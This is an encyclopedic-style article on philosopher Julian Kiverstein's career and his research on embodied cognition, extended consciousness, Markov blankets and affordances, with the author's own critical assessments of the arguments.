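# Julian Kiverstein: career and research in embodied cognition

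## Who is Julian Kiverstein, and what posts has he held?

Julian Kiverstein is a philosopher of cognitive science who works in the psychiatry department of Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital. His main subject is embodied cognition, a research programme which holds that the body and its interactions with the environment are part of thinking, or are needed to explain it. He has also written about consciousness, the experience of time, mental illness and play. He trained in London and Edinburgh and taught at the University of Amsterdam from 2011 to 2016. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, has 69 entries under his name, most of them co-authored. In *Play & Meaningful Uncertainty*, a 2025 episode of the Love & Philosophy podcast, he said that all his work is collaborative and that he writes best in dialogue with someone.

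### The ideas behind the work

Cognitive science developed around the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. In this view, as Dove (2021) describes it in *Embodied Cognition*, the senses turn incoming energy into symbols, and the brain transforms the symbols according to rules to produce a sentence or the solution to a problem, all within the nervous system. Researchers in embodied cognition reject or revise this view. Many of them use the label 4E cognition, for embodied, embedded, extended and enactive, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to academic meetings in 2006 and 2007. "Extended" refers to the thesis that things outside the head, such as notebooks and tools, can be parts of a mind. Enactivism is the view that minds arise from the way living beings maintain themselves and act in their surroundings.

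"Affordance" is the psychologist James J. Gibson's term for a possibility for action that the environment offers to a creature with the right abilities. Andrea Hiott, who hosts the podcast, gives the example of an old piece of wood beside a lake. It offers a walker a seat and an insect a home, and it may be in the way of someone launching a boat.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors. Predictions pass from more abstract levels down towards the senses, and errors pass back up to correct the next predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is broader. He proposed that living things in general can be modelled as minimising free energy, a quantity that bounds how surprising their sensory states are. "Surprising" here means improbable for that kind of creature, so a fish on dry land is in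 a surprising state whether or not it feels surprised. Active inference applies the same idea to behaviour by modelling creatures as choosing the actions they expect to keep free energy low.

### London and Edinburgh

By his own account, Kiverstein did not know what philosophy was until he started doing it. In the University of Amsterdam's *Julian Kiverstein*, a long interview from the spring of 2016, he recalled that he had thought of becoming an analyst or a counsellor. As an undergraduate in the 1990s, already interested in Buddhism, he came across *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched the enactive approach. The book connected Buddhism with cognitive science and with phenomenology, the philosophical tradition of describing experience as people live through it. It used all three to ask how human experience fits into the physical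 world, a question he has worked on in some version ever since.

Kiverstein said in the interview that he did his undergraduate work first at King's College London and then at Birkbeck College. But in the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, he wrote that he had worked for an MPhil at Birkbeck nearly ten years earlier, under Scott Sturgeon and Sebastian Gardner, so at least part of his time there was postgraduate. He also began the thesis project there. He credited Sturgeon with teaching him precision and Gardner with giving him a love of the phenomenologists.

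Kiverstein completed his PhD at the University of Edinburgh in 2005. Denis Walsh supervised him over five years, and Matt Nudds worked with him in the final stages. His thesis was titled *Naturalising Phenomenology: Using Phenomenology to Close the Explanatory Gap*. The explanatory gap is the apparent gulf between any scientific description of the brain and what it is like to have an experience.

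In *Naturalising Phenomenology*, Kiverstein (2005) set out to resolve a conflict between naturalism and phenomenology. Naturalists take science to be the best guide to what exists. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and his successors Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty replied that consciousness helps to shape the world people experience, so an objective science must always leave something out. Kiverstein accepted their view of experience but rejected the conclusion they drew from it. His argument concerned what he called subjective facts, meaning situations that essentially involve a subject of experience. A flower's looking pink is such a fact, because it has to look pink to someone. The anti-naturalist reasons that subjective facts exist, that science admits only objective facts, and that no fact can be both. Kiverstein denied the last step, arguing that a fact can essentially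 involve a subject and still belong to nature, provided a naturalist can explain what it is to be a subject.

His argument depends mostly on that proviso. Kiverstein proposed that a creature becomes a subject of experience when it has representations with "reflexive content", which concern the creature itself even if it is not thinking about itself. Seeing a cup as within reach would be a simple example, since what one sees depends on the length of one's arm. He called such representations implicit self-representations, and he drew on embodied accounts of perception to explain how a natural creature could come to have them.

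I think one could fairly object that something might have such representations and feel nothing, which would leave the gap open. Kiverstein's argument is stronger against the claim that naturalism cannot *in principle* accommodate subjective facts than against this objection, and he promised his positive account of consciousness only "in broad brushstrokes".

Much of his later method is already in the thesis. He adopted Varela's proposal that descriptions of experience and findings in cognitive science should constrain each other, so that either can reveal mistakes in the other. He was still citing Varela for the idea on the podcast twenty years later. The thesis also relied on representation, but he later moved away from this. In a 2015 paper with the Amsterdam philosopher Erik Rietveld, he argued for an account of how a mind can be directed at things without having mental content.

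After his doctorate, Kiverstein stayed in Edinburgh as a postdoctoral researcher on a project about consciousness, and then as a teaching fellow. He founded and directed a master's programme, Mind, Language and Embodied Cognition. He also wrote about the field's lack of an agreed doctrine. In 2009 he and Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers who proposed the extended mind, introduced an issue of the journal *Topoi* with "Mind embodied, embedded, enacted: One church or many?" In "The Meaning of Embodiment" (2012), he distinguished three views of what embodiment means. He thought their basic disagreement was over whether a science of embodied cognition can keep the computational theory of mind.

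### The neurophilosophy post in Amsterdam

In April 2011 Kiverstein became assistant professor of neurophilosophy at the University of Amsterdam. Neurophilosophy, which is philosophy that draws on evidence from the brain sciences, was a new field there. Martin Stokhof and Patricia Pisters had initiated the post to establish the subject at the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, which was already known internationally for its research on logic and language. As Kiverstein understood the plan, the institute would add the philosophy of cognitive science and neuroscience, and he would connect the philosophers, the people who build models of cognition and the neuroscientists.

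Five years on, he thought this had worked with the students but had done less to break down "entrenched institutional structures". He told the interviewer that media studies and the university's Brain and Cognition research area strongly supported neurophilosophy, but that there was "no support (and occasionally outright hostility)" from within philosophy. As evidence, he cited the response to a letter and article published on 9 March 2016 in *Folia*, the university's news magazine. Students who wanted to keep the subject had initiated both, and philosophers from around the world had written about why a university should teach it. He said nobody in philosophy at Amsterdam had responded so far. He found it surprising that philosophers would isolate themselves from other disciplines when the humanities were under threat.

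This is only Kiverstein's account, given when his contract was about to end. A few weeks of silence is weak evidence of hostility. He also spoke of a "climate of cuts", which could explain why a post ended even if nobody objected to its subject, and he did not say what reason the university gave. His remark about support from elsewhere is easier to corroborate. The University of Amsterdam's staff profile, *Dr. J.D. (Julian) Kiverstein*, lists four workshops and conferences he helped organise between March 2016 and February 2019, including "Worlding the Brain" and "Predictive Processing as an Interdisciplinary Concept". Pisters co-organised three of them.

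### The move to psychiatry

The contract ended in May 2016, and Kiverstein moved to the Academic Medical Center, the hospital that became part of Amsterdam UMC in 2018. He went there to work with Rietveld and the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys on how deep brain stimulation changes the everyday experience of people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had once thought of becoming a counsellor, so the move was not so surprising.

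He kept some ties with his former universities. In 2016 he planned to continue teaching a course with Machiel Keestra on current debates in the philosophy of the brain, part of Amsterdam's research master's in Brain and Cognitive Sciences. This may be why the undated staff profile places him in the Faculty of Science, at an institute for interdisciplinary studies. The University of Edinburgh's web page for Matthew Sims, a doctoral student, lists Kiverstein with Clark and Dave Ward, apparently as supervisors. Sims and Kiverstein later wrote papers together, including one on whether slime moulds can store memories outside their bodies.

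The latest dated evidence for his position is from 2025, when Hiott introduced him as a senior researcher in the psychiatry department at Amsterdam UMC. The episode's written description has "senior professor", but "senior researcher" is the safer reading because the episode's title agrees with Hiott's introduction. The information could be slightly older than the episode, since Hiott mentioned that the conversation had taken place perhaps half a year or more before its release. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* (Kiverstein and Miller, 2023) also lists a psychiatry affiliation for him.

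He was still presenting new work in 2026, when the programme for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's annual meeting in Utrecht listed him as a speaker on 1 July, without an affiliation. His talk was titled "Making sense of multi-functionality in the brain: an action-oriented cognitive ontology". A cognitive ontology is the inventory of mental functions, such as memory or attention, that neuroscientists use to classify their findings. Multi-functionality, the involvement of a single brain region in many different tasks, complicates any such inventory.

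In 2016, while in Amsterdam, Kiverstein was trying to finish a book for Palgrave Macmillan, *4e Cognition: the embodied, embedded, extended, enactive mind*, which seems never to have been published, at least under that title. He meant it to explain how the four Es relate to one another and to defend his own position, based on affordances, the dynamics of agent and environment, and social practices. It does not appear in the University of Amsterdam's list of his publications, which runs to 2022, or in *Julian Kiverstein*, a bibliography on the Swiss philosophy portal Philosophie.ch. Neither list includes *The Significance of Phenomenology*, another Palgrave monograph that an old biographical note on the podcast's website describes as in progress. The planned 4E book is easy to confuse with Oxford University Press' *The Oxford Handbook of 4E Cognition* (2018), a 960-page collection by many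 authors to which he contributed the chapter on extended cognition. The monograph he did publish, written with the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, is about whether consciousness extends beyond the brain.

### The edited volumes

Kiverstein has edited four collections of essays, three of them with other people. Cambridge University Press published *The Metaphysics of Consciousness*, which he edited with Pierfrancesco Basile and Pauline Phemister, in 2010 as a supplement in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's series. Its subject, what consciousness is and what place it has in the world, is close to that of his thesis. His own chapter is about how people can perceive movement and change, which take time, when all perceiving goes on in a present that has no duration. He argued that this is the same problem as explaining how experiences at different times join into one, as when someone hears a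 melody rather than separate notes.

Kiverstein and Michael Wheeler then edited *Heidegger and Cognitive Science*, published by Palgrave Macmillan in 2012. Both already had reasons to think Heidegger useful to cognitive science, although he was unsympathetic to scientific accounts of human existence. The second chapter of Kiverstein's thesis is about one of Heidegger's arguments against naturalism.

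The attraction is Heidegger's description of ordinary skilled activity. A carpenter at work normally treats a hammer as something for driving in nails, as part of a job that needs doing, without first inspecting it and calculating what to do with it. The carpenter thinks of it as a mere object only when it breaks or goes missing. If this is right, the computer picture of the mind has things in the wrong order, because it starts with a detached inner description of the world and then has to explain how anything in that description comes to matter to the person. Heidegger started with people already involved in a world where things matter, and treated detached description as a special case. Wheeler had argued in his 2005 book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* that embodied cognitive science needed a philosophical foundation of this kind, since the older science had inherited its own from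 Descartes.

Kiverstein's reason had more to do with method. In the 2016 interview, he said that cognitive scientists study how people think and act in everyday situations, and that phenomenology helps them describe those situations before they turn their questions into experiments. On this view, Heidegger gives a better description of what needs explaining. One can accept that description and still reject Heidegger's conclusion that science will never explain it, as Kiverstein had more or less done in his thesis.

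Philosophers who share this interest in Heidegger disagree about how much of the older science to abandon. Hubert Dreyfus, one of the contributors, held that skilled coping needs no inner representations of the world, while Wheeler accepted modest representations tied to particular actions. Between 2005 and 2015, Kiverstein's own position moved from an account of the subject built on representations towards one nearer to Dreyfus's.

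*Decomposing the Will* (Oxford University Press, 2013), which Kiverstein edited with Clark and Tillmann Vierkant, is about whether people consciously control what they do. Their introduction is called "Meeting the Zombie Challenge". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. Philosophers usually use zombies to argue about whether consciousness is physical, but the challenge in this book is more empirical. Psychologists and neuroscientists keep finding that automatic, unconscious processes produce behaviour that people attribute to their own conscious decisions. If enough behaviour is like that, people may be much closer to zombies than they suppose, and it becomes hard to say what the conscious will is for or why anyone should be responsible for anything.

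The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s. Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to report when they were first aware of wanting to. The brain activity leading up to the movement began about a third of a second before the moment they reported. Critics have long answered that a pointless flick of the wrist is a poor model for decisions that people think over, and that the reported times are unreliable. The editors instead suggested giving up the image of a central executive that issues commands, and "decomposing" the conscious will into several interlocking functions. A finding like Libet's might then count against one of those functions but not the others. It is much harder to settle whether the remaining functions are enough for responsibility, and I doubt that experiments alone could do it.

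Kiverstein edited the fourth volume, *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of the Social Mind*, alone. Philosophie.ch dates it to 2017, though some catalogues give 2016. His introduction is titled "Sociality and the Human Mind", and the book's broad question is how far human minds depend on life with other people. He had worked on part of that question since at least 2011, when he published a paper on "mentalizing", the ability to explain and predict what people do by working out what they think and want. The standard view in philosophy and psychology was that mentalizing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding others, but philosophers in the phenomenological tradition had denied that it is either. By 2015 Kiverstein was describing empathy as responsiveness to the affordances, or possibilities for action, that other people offer.

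## What has he argued about where the mind ends?

### One church or many?

In their 2009 introduction to the *Topoi* issue, Kiverstein and Clark asked whether the embodied, embedded approach has a "deep theoretical core" and how well its various projects fit together. Clark already suspected that two of the projects were in tension. A blogger who was editing a similar collection had been working on the same questions (*A Smorgasbord of "Situated" Projects*, 2009).

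Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, described one view of the body's role in the mind as a kind of functionalism, the view that what makes something a memory or a belief is the job it does, whatever it consists of. For a functionalist, the body matters because it joins the brain to tools and surroundings in a larger system, so a creature with a very different body could still have a mind like ours. Other researchers think the details of the human body help make human experience what it is. Alva Noë and Kevin O'Regan, for example, held that seeing consists in implicit knowledge of how movement changes what the senses receive. When someone's eyes travel along a straight line, the pattern on the retina stays the same, and knowing this is part of seeing the line as straight. Clark was not convinced, and thought this might only describe how brains like ours come to encode information about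 straightness.

Kiverstein's *The Meaning of Embodiment* (2012) describes three views of the body's role in thinking. In the most conservative view, the body supplies input and carries out instructions, and the brain may draw on its representations of the body, but thinking is still computation in the head. Body functionalists hold that the body links outside resources to the brain's machinery. They can also keep the computational theory of mind, as long as they accept that computation can extend beyond the brain.

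Body enactivists reject the computer theory, arguing that no computational account can explain the common sense people use in everyday practical life. For example, a waiter who sees a toddler heading for the kitchen door knows at once that the drinks order can wait. A programmer could write a rule for that, but would then need an exception for when the toddler's father is a step behind, and further rules for deciding when such exceptions apply.

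Kiverstein tried to reconcile body functionalism with body enactivism. This is hard because the enactivists' argument is about what any computation can achieve. If it is sound, it also applies to computation spread over the body and a notebook.

### Seeing through touch and sound

Sensory substitution devices make these disagreements concrete. They turn a camera's image into touch or sound for people with impaired vision. One well-known system scans the image from left to right about once a second, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness, so a bright line that slopes upwards becomes a rising tone. Other devices press or vibrate the pattern onto the skin. With practice, and especially when they control the camera themselves, some users report perceiving objects in front of them instead of sensations on their back or tongue.

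In "Substituting the Senses" (2015), Kiverstein, Mirko Farina and Clark argued that sensory substitution devices work because sensory areas of the brain can process some kinds of information regardless of which sense delivers it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to tell the senses apart by their neurobiology. If the "visual" cortex can process information about shape that arrives through the ears, activity there does not establish that the person is seeing.

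Clark did not think the device could be part of what makes the user's experience conscious, although he had helped to propose the extended mind. In "Spreading the Joy?" (2009), he examined the argument that brain, body and world are so entangled that together they produce a pattern of activity over time that the brain could not produce alone. He replied that the world might shape the brain's activity without being part of the machinery of experience. His more specific reason for doubt was that consciousness may depend on very fast coordination between neurons. Because the body passes on only the slower changes in the signals it receives, loops through the world would then be too slow to contribute to that coordination.

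In their 2011 paper on whether sensory substitution extends the conscious mind, Kiverstein and Farina had already agreed with Clark's criticisms of one standard argument, which starts from the fact that similar experiences can go with different brain activity. But they thought that part of the argument survived, and that Clark should accept sensory substitution as a case of extended consciousness. A user's experience of distant things depends on moving the camera and on the regular way the sounds or touches then change, much as a sighted person's depends on moving the eyes.

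The comparison with eyes helps only if eyes are part of the machinery of visual experience. Someone who thinks the retina merely sends signals to the place where experience happens will say the same about the camera. Kiverstein needed an argument that the loop through the world does more than deliver signals, and he developed one with Michael Kirchhoff, a philosopher at the University of Wollongong in Australia.

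### The third wave

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's book, *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing* (2019), belongs to what the philosopher John Sutton called the third wave of work on the extended mind. They explained how the waves differ in a blog post about the book, *2. Third-wave extended mind and predictive processing*. In the original argument, which Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998, a man with a failing memory, Otto, looks up addresses in a notebook. If the notebook guides him as memory guides other people, its location outside his head is no reason to exclude it from his mind. Second-wave theorists stressed that tools are useful because they do things brains do not. Written notation, for example, makes new kinds of mathematics possible.

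Third-wave theorists add that neither the person nor the tool is fully formed before the person starts using the tool. Kiverstein and Farina had made a related point in "Embraining Culture" (2011), writing in its PhilArchive abstract that brains "literally grow to work in close partnership" with the resources people regularly use. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein also disagreed with Clark about what assembles an extended mind. Clark thought the brain does, while they thought cultural practices often do, as when a child doing long multiplication on paper follows a method that other people developed over centuries. They said that no single person need coordinate a group such as a navy ship's crew.

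Kiverstein has since moved further from the comparison with what goes on in the head. A slime mould has no neurons, but it leaves a trail of slime that it tends to avoid, which keeps it from searching the same ground twice. In a 2022 paper on slime moulds, Matthew Sims and Kiverstein argued that an organism can have this sort of extended memory without a nervous system or anything that does a brain's job.

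For consciousness, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020) chose an example very different from the notebook. *Attuning to the World* discusses the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture, which people tend to notice when they lose it. The writer Eva Hoffman, who moved from Poland to Vancouver at thirteen, recalled that she could not comprehend what was in front of her. The example suits their purpose because this feeling can last for weeks, and it is less obvious that split-second timing in the brain fully determines it.

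They modelled the experience as a mismatch between *P\**, what the person expects, and *Pₒ*, the cultural practices that actually produce what she sees and hears:

C = D_KL[P* ‖ Pₒ] = Σ P*(x) ln(P*(x) / Pₒ(x))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose Eva expects people to greet her with a kiss eight times in ten and a handshake twice, but people in Vancouver kiss once in ten times and shake hands the other nine. The divergence is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(2/9), or about 1.36. If her expectations matched the local practice, it would be zero. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reasoned that the experience cannot be in the brain alone, because the brain supplies only one of the two distributions.

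But either the feeling or the mismatch can occur without the other. A newcomer who hasn't yet noticed that the customs differ may feel at home, and someone who wrongly believes that everyone finds her manners odd may feel like a foreigner in her own town. The feeling seems to depend on the mismatch a person perceives, and she might perceive it entirely in her brain.

### Causes and parts

Critics of the extended mind often make a similar but more general complaint, that its defenders confuse what causes a mental process with what constitutes it. The sun causes sunburn, for example, but is not part of the sunburn.

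Kirchhoff and Kiverstein replied that the critics have the wrong idea of constitution. Philosophers usually take it to hold at an instant, in the way that a lump of clay makes up a statue at noon, whereas causes can come before their effects. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein thought the usual view suits statues but not processes, because no process exists at an instant. They noted that even water gets its familiar properties from clusters of molecules that constantly form and break up. They proposed diachronic constitution, in which what makes up a process unfolds over time and can include some of its causes. They therefore distinguished "constituent causes" from "mere causes". In a comment under *5. Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness*, another post in the series, Kiverstein said that one kind of constitution is a kind of causation.

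They suggested identifying the constituent causes by asking what would happen if someone intervened. If Eva found the Polish district of Vancouver, the mismatch would shrink and her distress would probably ease, so they counted cultural practice as a constituent, but oxygen in the air as only a background cause. They also used this distinction to answer the worry that a mind which includes culture will soon include everything.

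They are right that mental processes take time and that the standard definition of constitution fits them badly, but it doesn't follow that the processes extend outside the skull. An epileptic seizure also unfolds over time, and it can happen entirely inside the head. The intervention test doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who thinks culture is only a cause would also expect Eva to feel better in the Polish district.

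Kirchhoff and Kiverstein also asked readers to imagine Eva and an exact neural duplicate, one at home in Poland and the other in Vancouver. They held that only the woman in Vancouver would feel culture shock. Yet the two would see and hear different things, so their brains would not stay identical for long. If their brains somehow did, it is hard to see why only one woman would feel lost. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein said that brains cannot always be moved from one setting to another without changing how they work. That may well be true, but a critic can accept that a setting affects the brain without accepting that it is part of the mind.

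Dreams raise a related difficulty, since Eva could dream in Vancouver that she was happily back in Poland. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein answered that dreams reuse the neural processes of waking life and so depend indirectly on a history of contact with the world. This makes the notion of constitution very loose, because if the dreamer's childhood partly constitutes a dream, it is hard to say what would count as merely a cause of it.

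In *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, Facchin and Negro (2020) argued that the book relies on the entanglement argument Clark had examined, and that the machinery of consciousness is probably still in the head. In *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023) replied to each of their challenges without conceding any.

### Drawing the boundary with a Markov blanket

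If minds can extend, something has to determine how far. In "How to Determine the Boundaries of the Mind" (2019), Kirchhoff and Kiverstein proposed a criterion that uses Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced these in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities in networks. An arrow in such a network runs from a "parent" variable to a "child" that depends directly on it. The Markov blanket of a variable X consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents:

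MB(X) = parents(X) ∪ children(X) ∪ co-parents(X)

For anyone who knows the values of the blanket, nothing else in the network improves the estimate of X:

P(X | MB(X), everything else) = P(X | MB(X))

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

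```
burglar  → movement ← cat
movement → alarm    ← power surge
alarm    → Gloria phones
alarm    → John phones ← tinnitus
```

The blanket of "movement" is {burglar, cat, alarm, power surge}. It includes the surge because, if the alarm has gone off, learning of a surge makes movement less likely. The phone calls are left out because they add no information about movement once you know whether the alarm went off.

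Karl Friston applied the idea to living things by dividing the blanket into sensory and active states. The outside affects the inside only through sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through active states. This resembles a common-sense picture, which Chalmers had used against extended consciousness, in which the mind stops at perception and action. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy drew the boundary around the central nervous system and concluded that the brain has to infer everything beyond it.

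Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *3. The Markov Blanketed Mind*, accepted that a Markov blanket marks the mind's boundary, but disagreed with Hohwy about where it lies. They argued that blankets occur at many scales, from parts of cells to whole organisms, and that the one that matters for the mind surrounds the system that keeps its prediction errors low on average over the long run. That system is at least the whole embodied agent, and sometimes includes things outside the body. A spider catches its food with its web, so the blanket can go around both. Otto would make constant errors without his notebook, and he keeps it up to date, so the notebook falls inside his blanket. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, had also argued against Hohwy that blankets pick out neither a unique nor a fixed boundary.

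Facchin later objected that the method is circular, and the alarm network helps to show why. If "movement" and "alarm" together are the inside, their blanket becomes {burglar, cat, power surge, Gloria phones, John phones, tinnitus}. The alarm was part of the boundary and is now within it, though nothing in the house has changed. One has to choose the inside before one can find its blanket. Likewise, Otto's notebook is inside if the chosen system is Otto with his notebook, and outside if it is Otto's brain. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein choose the larger system because of its long-run success in avoiding error. But then that reason, rather than the blanket, determines the boundary, and a critic can reply that Otto's brain keeps the errors low and the notebook is a useful tool.

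### Mistaking the map for the territory

Jelle Bruineberg, the first author of the alarm paper, had written with Kiverstein on the free energy principle. He and his colleagues objected that users of the principle had treated a feature of statistical models as a physical boundary. They called the original tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket". The variables in a Pearl blanket depend partly on how much detail the modeller wants. Adding the state of John's phone battery to the network, for instance, expands John's blanket from {alarm, tinnitus} to include it, although nothing in the street has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues accepted that blankets might mark real boundaries, but said that this claim needs philosophical premises that the mathematics cannot supply.

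In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson answered that critics like these commit a fallacy when they infer that a model is only a useful instrument because it is not literally true of its target. Physicists learn about real engines from Sadi Carnot's model of a perfectly reversible engine, which nobody could build. In the same way, a Markov blanket could represent an organism's boundary indirectly and approximately, without being the boundary. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff made the same case in a short commentary published with Bruineberg's paper.

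This is convincing as a defence of scientific realism. Idealised models can tell us about real things, and few realists have thought otherwise. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) also thought Bruineberg's division too sharp. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, they described a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real.

The reply is much less successful as a defence of the 2019 proposal. Bruineberg and colleagues had argued that someone has to give an independent reason for thinking that a particular blanket represents a real boundary, not that no blanket can. Carnot's engine is a good model partly because engineers can identify an engine and measure its efficiency without the model. Nobody has a comparable way of checking where Otto's mind stops, which is why Kirchhoff and Kiverstein wanted a criterion in the first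 place. They and Robertson also accepted that the free energy principle applies to more than living things. They said, correctly, that this is no argument against realism, but it does mean that a blanket alone is not enough to distinguish a mind from any other system that has one.

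## What did he and Erik Rietveld develop in Amsterdam?

Kiverstein worked with Rietveld, who also co-founded a studio for art and architecture, on how people know what to do next. A kitchen makes hundreds of actions possible, and a cook ignores nearly all of them, usually without thinking about it. Kiverstein and Rietveld wanted to explain this without supposing that the cook consults an inner model of the kitchen. They developed their account, the skilled intentionality framework, with Jelle Bruineberg and others. "Intentionality" here means that the mind is directed at something, whether or not the person intends to do anything.

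### Affordances and grip

Psychologists had mostly applied the idea of affordances to movements such as walking, reaching and grasping. In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances*, Rietveld and Kiverstein (2014) argued that it applies much more widely, because what an environment offers depends on the skills of those who live in it, and people have many skills. They defined affordances as relations between "aspects of a material environment" and the abilities available in a form of life. They took the phrase "form of life" from Ludwig Wittgenstein and used it for the regular ways of doing things that a kind of animal, or a group of people, shares.

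A gas cooker affords making soup because there are people who cook. It affords this even when the only person in the kitchen is a three-year-old who cannot cook. If everyone gave up cooking, the cooker would still exist but would no longer have this affordance. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) argued that skill gives a person access to an affordance that is already there. A girl may know what bicycles are for before she can ride one, but she experiences the pedals and handlebars differently once she can balance.

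The landscape of affordances is everything the environment offers to a form of life. The field of affordances is the much smaller set that matters to one individual at a given moment. Suppose a cook is making onion soup for friends. The landscape includes the oven, the radio, the phone and a drawer of spare batteries. When the onions start to burn, the heat control and the wooden spoon stand out to her, the stock a little less, and the batteries not at all. Skilled intentionality means being open and responsive to several relevant affordances at once, as she is here.

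Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld (2019), in *The field and landscape of affordances*, explained why psychology needs the concepts of both a landscape and a field. A letter box always affords posting a letter, but it attracts only people who have one to post. A football trainer who sees a gap between defenders that the striker has missed can shout to point it out, because the gap is in the landscape before it is in the striker's field. They added that people keep remaking the landscape by acting on it, as riders, drivers and bricklayers did with Broadway in New York. Outside philosophy, Einarsson and Ziemke (2017) used the distinction in *Exploring the Multi-Layered Affordances of Composing and Performing Interactive Music* to describe how a composer guides the attention of singers who perform with responsive computers.

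On this account, a tendency towards an optimal grip moves an affordance from the landscape into the field. The idea comes from Merleau-Ponty, who observed that a visitor to a gallery feels drawn to the distance from which a painting looks best. In the same way, the cook feels the smell of burning as a tension and relieves it by turning down the heat, without first forming a goal and working out how to achieve it. Her grip only tends towards the optimal because, by the time the onions are right, something else may need her attention, such as thirsty guests.

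This describes skilled cooking well, but it may explain less than it seems to. The onions stand out because dealing with them would improve her grip, and what counts as an improvement depends on what she cares about. This raises the question of why she cares about that now. Kiverstein and Rietveld described the person and her surroundings as one self-organising system that moves towards equilibrium, as when a hungry animal finds food. A biologist can say what equilibrium is for hunger without asking what attracts the animal, but this is much harder to do for someone who wants her soup to be good enough for her friends.

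A skilled person also has to be ready to switch tasks, as a cook does when the doorbell rings. In *Metastable attunement and real-life skilled behavior* (Bruineberg, Seifert et al., 2021), Rietveld, Kiverstein and their colleagues called this readiness metastable attunement. A metastable system tends both to settle into its existing patterns and to form new ones, so it never gets stuck. For example, a boxer stands at a distance from the punchbag from which a jab, a hook and an uppercut are all possible. They also cited a study of expert ice climbers, who often crossed their ice tools although this doesn't help with balance. After watching videos of their own climbs, the climbers said they had been feeling for existing holes in the ice. This is good evidence that experts explore while they act, though a psychologist who believes in inner models could accept all of it.

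Some ecological psychologists, who follow Gibson, object instead that people may lack the information they need to perceive some affordances. The height of a step affects the light that reaches the eye, so people can see whether they could climb it. It is less clear how a diner could pick up from the light that the food on the next table is not for her. If nothing carries that information, she cannot perceive the affordance, and it cannot guide what she does. Bruineberg and colleagues replied that the information need not follow from a physical law, because the regularities of a familiar place are usually reliable enough. That is plausible for restaurants, but to support it with evidence, someone would have to identify the regularity in a particular case and show that people behave differently when an experimenter disturbs it.

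### Thought without content

In philosophy, a mental state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way and so can be true or false. Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne had proposed that the most basic kind of intentionality has no content. A frog snaps at flies because it evolved to respond to them, and it need not represent anything *as* a fly. On their view, content arises only with human social practices.

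Kiverstein and Rietveld agreed that there is intentionality without content, but they did not think responses like the frog's were a good model of it. Thermostats and missile guidance systems also respond to specific targets, and need no skill or understanding to do so. A single response also doesn't capture how an animal is ready for several things at once. When a rabbit eating a carrot hears a rustle in the bushes, its hole immediately becomes more attractive, but the carrot still matters a little.

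These criticisms partly target a reconstruction of Hutto and Satne's view. Hutto and Satne had written little about what the responses involve, and Kiverstein and Rietveld filled in the details from Wheeler's account of mechanisms that only specific triggers set off. Hutto and Satne could say that a rabbit has many tendencies whose strengths change with the situation. Kiverstein and Rietveld accepted that the two views are compatible, and that a tick might be as simple as the frog in the example.

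They also criticized the division of intentionality into two kinds. They thought that using words is another skill, and that animals already have standards of their own. A weaver bird adjusts its nest when the knots are poor, so it can do better or worse without being right or wrong about anything. On this view, humans happen to have a form of life in which truth also matters.

That still doesn't explain the step from doing well to being right. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier competently followed the practices of astronomy when he posited a planet between Mercury and the Sun, but there was no such planet. Kiverstein and Rietveld rightly said that the world can correct a practice, but a theory of content mainly has to explain how a practice comes to make claims that the world can correct. Other philosophers have had the same argument about Hutto's work with Erik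 Myin. *From Deed to Word* (2019) presents practices that involve content as a further extension of action, with no difference in kind, while *A twofold tale of one mind* (Myin and van den Herik, 2020) defends the distinction against the charge that it leaves gaps.

### Planning and language

When someone catches a ball or stirs a pan, she is responding to something in front of her. But a cook may also plan a dinner days ahead, decide against fish because a guest is allergic, and wonder what she would do if the shop were shut. The usual explanation is that she has inner states that stand in for the absent things. If the framework can't explain these thoughts without such states, it explains only part of the mind.

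Rietveld and Kiverstein deny any divide between "higher" and "lower" cognition. A European Research Council Starting Grant funded Rietveld's project on this question, Affords-Higher, which supported Kiverstein's 2019 work on the field and landscape. Their main example of planning is architecture. Architects work towards a building that does not exist by switching between drawings, models and other ways of visualising it, each of which gives them something present to respond to. The cook's shopping list does the same for her, but someone has to think of the dish before writing down the ingredients, and the example does little to explain how.

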